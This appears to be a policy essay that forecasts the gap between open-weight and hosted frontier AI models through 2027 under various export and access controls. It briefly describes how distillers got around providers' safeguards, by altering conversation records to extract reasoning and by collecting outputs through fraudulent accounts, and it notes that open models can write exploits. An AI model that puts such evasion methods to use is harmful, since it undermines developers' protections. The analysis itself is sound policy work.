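Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that open models with exploit-writing skills like those of Mythos Preview had arrived within five months of its announcement. Mythos Preview was open only to selected partners, so a rival would have had great trouble distilling it. (Epoch AI still put GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview on its cybersecurity index, so "like" is a little generous.)

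The 84 days between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo give a rough ceiling on the time distillation saves, since Amazon could hardly run a secret distillation campaign against its American rivals. Distillation would save the full 84 days only if it explained the whole difference. Amazon's better access to chips makes the comparison understate the saving, while its weaker incentive to give away its best work makes the comparison overstate it. The evidence is compatible with a saving of a few weeks to about three months, and I would not trust a narrower range until somebody publishes an experiment on a large model.

 

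### Stolen weights

Stealing the weights of a hosted model could eliminate the entire lag, including the lead that laboratories keep private, because the copy would have every ability the original had on the day of the theft. The thief would still need chips, because running the largest models for many users takes a great deal of computing power.

No leading open-weight model is publicly known to have come from stolen weights. The nearest precedent is a January 2024 leak, when an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral posted the weights of an older Mistral model online. Mistral recognised its model within days. A developer that published a stolen model under its own name would also risk being caught, since the owner could compare the weights directly. A thief would gain more by using the model privately to train other models or help with research, and the theft would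 then appear in the measurements only as an unexplained improvement in another developer's next release.

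## Forecasting the gap through 2027 under different controls

If the rules of early December 2026 stay in force, the best open-weight model will probably trail the best public hosted one by four to five months in December 2027, about a month more than in December 2026. Stricter checks on who uses hosted models might add two weeks. These estimates start from what earlier controls achieved and then account for the ways open developers keep up.

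### What earlier controls achieved

| Case | Estimated delay | Cost | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet mainframes | 0–3 years of a 7–8-year lag | Part of the $1.2–2 billion a year that all American controls cost the country in 1985 | Factories used technology badly, and copying kept the lag steady |
| Soviet minicomputers | 0–3 years of a 4–6-year lag | Part of the same total | The same weak factories |
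| Soviet disks | Up to 5 years of a 10-year lag | Part of the same total | Smugglers could not supply precise manufacturing |
| Fast computers, 1990s | About 2 years for a given speed, more for true supercomputers | About 5 percent of high-tech exports, for all American controls together | Buyers could upgrade or link ordinary machines |
| Encryption, 1995–2000 | Up to 5 years for ordinary users, almost none for determined ones | No reliable total | Anyone could copy a program |
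| Chinese AI chips | 1–3 years of a 4-year lag | Up to $1 billion a month in Nvidia sales, less what it sold elsewhere | One company makes the key machines |

Six cases are a small sample, and three of them come from one embargo against one badly run economy. The estimates of delay have wide ranges, and most of the cost figures cover a whole system of controls. Five of the six cases concern machines. CoCom also tried to hold back particular countries, whereas a developer anywhere, including the United States, can publish an open-weight model.

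The cases still help to rule out extreme forecasts. Controls account for perhaps a quarter of a typical Soviet lag, and a quarter to three-quarters of Huawei's. If they accounted for the same shares of a three-month gap between closed and open models, they would be responsible for about three weeks to a little over two months of it.

Controls worked best when the buyer needed a physical machine that few companies could make, and worst when one person with an ordinary computer could make a copy. Hosted models share features of both cases. Only a few American companies sell access to the best ones, and they can cut a customer off, but the customer receives text, which is as easy to copy as a cipher. *Hard Then, Harder Now* also predicts that controls will weaken over time as the target adapts and allies tire of them, so their effect may be larger in the first year than in the fifth.

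### A model of the gap

Open developers keep up by several routes, including their own research, published methods, new staff, distillation and rented or smuggled chips. A control closes part of a route, and developers then replace part of what they lost. Adding this up over all the routes gives:

> gap under a control = today's gap + Σ (months the route saves × share the control closes × share not replaced)

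Take distillation alone and assume the following:

- Today's gap is 3 months.
- Distillation saves open developers 3 months.
- A control closes 40 percent of it.
- Developers cannot replace two-thirds of what they lose.

The control then adds 3 × 0.4 × 0.67, or 0.8 months, widening the gap to 3.8 months. A perfect control that left developers no replacement would add the full 3 months, so under these assumptions no policy against distillation could widen the gap beyond 6 months.

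Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Low value | Gap | High value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's gap | 2 months | 2.8 | 6 months | 6.8 |
| Months distillation saves | 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Share the control closes | 20 percent | 3.4 | 80 percent | 4.6 |
| Share not replaced | One-third | 3.4 | All | 4.2 |

The starting gap affects the total most, but it doesn't change what the control adds, which is 0.8 months in either case. That addition is the product of the other three numbers, so errors in them compound. Halving all three would cut the addition to an eighth of its size, or about three days.

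The model treats the routes as separate, but they are not entirely separate. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes a former Alibaba engineer who says distillation appeals to developers short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it. A developer who loses both hosted models and rented chips has fewer ways to compensate, so closing both routes at once could widen the gap by more than the sum of their separate effects.

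### What distillation is worth

The Reuters report on AsiaOne also describes a dispute about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side had an interest in its answer, since the official was defending a policy and the developers wanted credit for their work.

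Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that distillation is becoming less valuable. Developers use a hosted model's answers mainly near the start of post-training, when about a million worked examples can teach a model new ways of reasoning. The long period of reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and a smaller one, which could be open, sometimes works better.

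Computing power offers another way to estimate the saving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. It guesses that distillation lets a follower reach similar abilities with several times less computing, but not ten times less. Suppose the saving is threefold. A tenfold disadvantage then shrinks to an effective 3.3-fold one, and open developers in roughly that position were four months behind in early 2026. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the disadvantage, as in the formula for turning a performance ratio into time, distillation saves:

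> 4 × log 3 ÷ log 3.3 ≈ 3.7 months

A twofold saving would be worth only 1.7 months, while a fivefold saving would be worth more than nine. The calculation also covers only computing power, so it cannot settle the question. It does suggest that three months is possible, although the comparison between Moonshot and Amazon made that look like the top of the range.

Developers of hosted models have been trying to close this route. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October Anthropic stopped letting users alter the record of a conversation, a method they had used to draw out its models' reasoning.

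These measures seem to have had some effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the model was late, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that Z.ai then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. The delay would be about a month and had more than one cause, and the report relies on an anonymous source. It is still the most direct evidence so far that blocking distillation delays developers.

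Developers also found replacements quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes Moonshot switching to other models for distillation after OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, Z.ai's own research made up for part of what it had lost.

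The share of fraudulent accounts that a company closes can also overstate its success. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Blocking 90 percent of MiniMax's requests would still have left it with about 10 billion tokens, more than twice the amount needed to distil R1. On this evidence, it is fairly optimistic to assume that safeguards at only one or two companies would remove 40 percent of the benefit.

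### Rented chips and slower releases

The November rule on foreign data centres threatens another source of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027. The same rule could delay GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

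Longer intervals widen the gap even if each model is just as good on its release day. If hosted models improve steadily, then:

> average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 2.1 months behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot released models of that quality every six months, the average lag would be 5.1 months, or 8.1 months if it released them every twelve. If Z.ai published an equally good model halfway between those yearly releases, the average would be 5.1 months again. Moonshot can also release faster than its usual schedule, as it did with K3.1 Pro, which came out about 100 days after K3.

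Losing overseas computing would therefore delay the open developers as a group by perhaps two months, less than it would delay Moonshot. The rule would probably cut off only part of that computing. It requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre, so some chips already installed abroad may stay in use. A company could also rent amounts below the limit in many places, much as buyers in the 1990s linked ordinary computers. However, training a large model requires constant exchange of data and works badly across distant sites. Smuggled and Chinese-made chips can replace some of the lost computing. If the rule cuts off half of the overseas computing and developers replace two-fifths of that loss, it adds 0.6 months to the gap.

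The market has started to react. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent in less than a month. New supply could also have lowered the price.

### Abilities a control can still protect

No control can withhold an ability that people can already download. The 1995 study of computer limits turned this into a test for thresholds, and its equivalent for AI models is:

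> ability of the best open-weight model < ability the control protects

The June order failed this test for the skill that prompted it, because an older open model could write the same demonstration. Open models have since gone further. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting access to hosted models can't keep that skill from anyone who can pay that much.

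For abilities that pass the test, the protection lasts only as long as the gap, less the time it takes to impose the control:

> months of protection = gap for that ability − months before the control starts

In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. A rule that took three months to write after a model's release would protect that model's hacking skills for one to four months. The June order came within days, so it could have protected them for almost the whole period. If it had stayed in force, it would have protected Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks for about five months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it.

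New hosted models keep adding abilities, so there is always something worth protecting. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI data showing that Chinese models have gained hacking skills since early 2025 but have stayed behind American ones. But a fixed list of protected abilities would go out of date within two or three quarters. The 2025 rule on model weights avoided this by exempting any closed model weaker than the best open one.

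*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was about four months longer on private tests than on public ones, so officials who used public scores to set a threshold might lift controls several months too early.

### Leaders that use their own models for research

The model above assumes that only the controls change how fast anyone progresses. That assumption could fail if AI systems take over more of AI research. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected them to grow within a few years. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so the gains were probably larger by December.

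The leaders have more chips to run research agents, and they can use their models before anyone else. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis supposes, it had the model for 114 days before the public got Fable 5. A developer with weaker tools improves its next tools more slowly, as Soviet chip designers did.

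Open developers would speed up too. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, reports that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which makes research experiments cheaper. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, writes that distillation gives the follower today's skills and a better starting position for developing its next models.

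The size of the effect depends on how much faster each side becomes. Let s be the leader's speed and f the follower's, compared with 2026, and let L be the starting gap. After t months the leader has gained s × t and the follower is at f × t − L. The leader was at that level after (f × t − L) ÷ s months, so the gap is:

> gap after t months = t × (1 − f/s) + L/s

Suppose the leader works one and a half times as fast throughout 2027 and the gap starts at 3 months:

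| Follower's speed | Gap in December 2027 | Same gap in months of 2026 progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no faster) | 6 months | 9 |
| 1.25 | 4 months | 6 |
| 1.5 (as fast as the leader) | 2 months | 3 |

If both sides speed up equally, the time gap shrinks to two months, but the open model remains just as far behind in ability. In the middle case, the time gap grows by only a month, while the difference in ability doubles. Each month of lead represents a larger difference in ability when progress is faster, so a government could see a stable time gap while the gap in ability grows.

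None of this requires an export control. But if the follower relies partly on the leader's public models for research, restricting access to them could slow its research as well as its training. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be, and open developers can use their own models for much of the same work.

### Developers who stop publishing, and leaders who earn less

One company's decision to keep its weights private could change the gap as much as a perfect control on distillation. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. If Moonshot had kept the K3.1 Pro weights private, the measured gap would have been up to about six months instead of three, depending on whether another Chinese model ranked between the two.

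Some developers have changed their minds about releasing models openly. Epoch AI cites Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that open models were the path forward. By 2026 Meta was planning a closed flagship, with open versions to follow "eventually." Alibaba also showed signs of releasing fewer of its best models openly. Baidu went the other way and opened its models after the success of DeepSeek-R1. Controls could influence these choices, because a developer that pays more for each model has more reason to keep it closed and charge for it. If Moonshot did that, the open-closed gap would widen even if Chinese companies fell no further behind American ones.

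Lost revenue, by contrast, would tend to narrow the gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that after the June order even Palantir, an American defence contractor, was advising customers to use open weights so they could "control their fate." Interconnects suggests that hosted developers may gain by training directly on feedback from their users, and customers who leave no longer provide it.

Revenue lost to access controls would probably have little effect on the gap through 2027. If the controls cost a leader 20 percent of its revenue and it cut its computing by the same share, its advantage in computing would fall by a factor of 1.25. The gap would then narrow by about 0.7 months, according to the calculation used for distillation. The cut would probably be smaller, since investors pay for much of the computing before customers do. Over five or ten years, the losses could matter more, as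 they did for American satellite makers.

### Forecasts for December 2027

Earlier forecasts of the gap based on its trend have been inaccurate. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but the best open model was 93 days behind on that date. scaling01 underestimated the pace of progress. In July it forecast that Chinese models would match its estimated score for Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a 90 percent range from late December 2026 to mid-June. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had tied with Fable 5.1, a newer model, on the Progress Index. The forecast used a different index, so this is not a strict test.

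The choice of index can reverse a forecast. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's trend lines had Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index they never caught up. SemiAnalysis finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era, but its figures fit that only loosely. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 or 6 months to match the first strong agents, depending on which hosted model is the target. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between Chinese and American developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

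A forecast therefore needs a rule for deciding whether it was right. On any given day, the gap is the number of days since a public hosted model first reached the score of the best open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The forecast is judged against the average gap over December 2027. If the firm drops the index, Epoch AI's general index can replace it, using the estimated scores and ignoring the statistical uncertainty. By the same rule, the gap for December 2026 will be about 3.5 months if nobody publishes a better open model before the new year. It is higher than 3 months because the gap grows each day that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains the best open model.

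The forecasts cover four regimes:

- **Present rules.** Chip controls stay as they were in early December 2026, including the November rule, and companies decide for themselves whom to serve.
- **Stricter account checks.** All the large American developers, including Google and Meta, verify business customers and share information about fraudulent accounts.
- **Allies only.** The government allows access to the best hosted models only from a list of allied countries.
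- **Best models withheld.** Developers give their strongest models to selected partners, and the public gets similar abilities about six months later.

The table gives the estimated probability, in percent, of each range of months:

| Regime | Under 2 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 6–9 | Over 9 | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 8 | 32 | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.6 months |
| Stricter account checks | 6 | 26 | 35 | 22 | 11 | 5.0 months |
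| Allies only | 6 | 25 | 34 | 23 | 12 | 5.1 months |
| Best models withheld, public gap | 60 | 22 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 months |
| Best models withheld, gap to partners' models | 2 | 10 | 21 | 33 | 34 | 7.5 months |

These probabilities are judgements. The middle estimates come mostly from the gap model, with distillation worth 1.5 months, about the middle of the range the evidence allows. Under present rules, safeguards at a few companies add 0.4 months and the November rule adds 0.6, which widens the gap from 3.5 to 4.5 months. The possibility that a leader speeds up or Moonshot stops publishing raises the estimate slightly and explains most of the 10 percent chance of a gap over nine months.

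Stricter checks would raise the share of distillation that is blocked to perhaps three-quarters, and cooperation between companies would leave distillers fewer teacher models to switch to. Together, these would add about half a month to the gap. They would not require banning anyone outside China, though honest customers would have to prove who they are.

Limiting access to allied countries would add only about three days more lead, far too little for anyone to detect. The main American developers already refuse Chinese customers, so the extra restriction would mostly stop front companies in neutral countries. Middlemen could then move to an allied country, as they did in the 1980s. Customers in India or Brazil would have a strong reason to use open models, and some would pay the companies that make them. The economic cost would be much higher than for account checks.

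Withholding the best models is the only regime that clearly widens the laboratories' lead. Rivals could not distil the withheld models, and partners would get new models a couple of months earlier than the public does now, but all public customers would get new abilities about four months later than they do now. The public gap would also shrink, with roughly a 20 percent chance that the best model anyone could freely use would be an open one. An outside tester would have to publish scores for the partners' models to resolve the forecast in the last row of the table.

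The three regimes with public access differ by half a month, while a single release can move the gap by two months or more. One year's result therefore could not show which of those policies worked better. Dates and experiments that bear directly on the model's inputs would be more informative:

| Observation | Change to the middle estimate under present rules |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K4 before April 2027 | Down by about half a month, since overseas computing mattered less than it said |
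| GLM-5.5 is still missing at the end of March 2027 | Up by about half a month |
| Moonshot and Z.ai keep their next flagships hosted | Up by about two months |
| Hosted models improve half as fast again and open ones do not | Up by about two months by the end of 2027 |
| An experiment on a very large model finds that distillation saves less than a month | Down by about a week, with almost no difference left between present rules and stricter checks |
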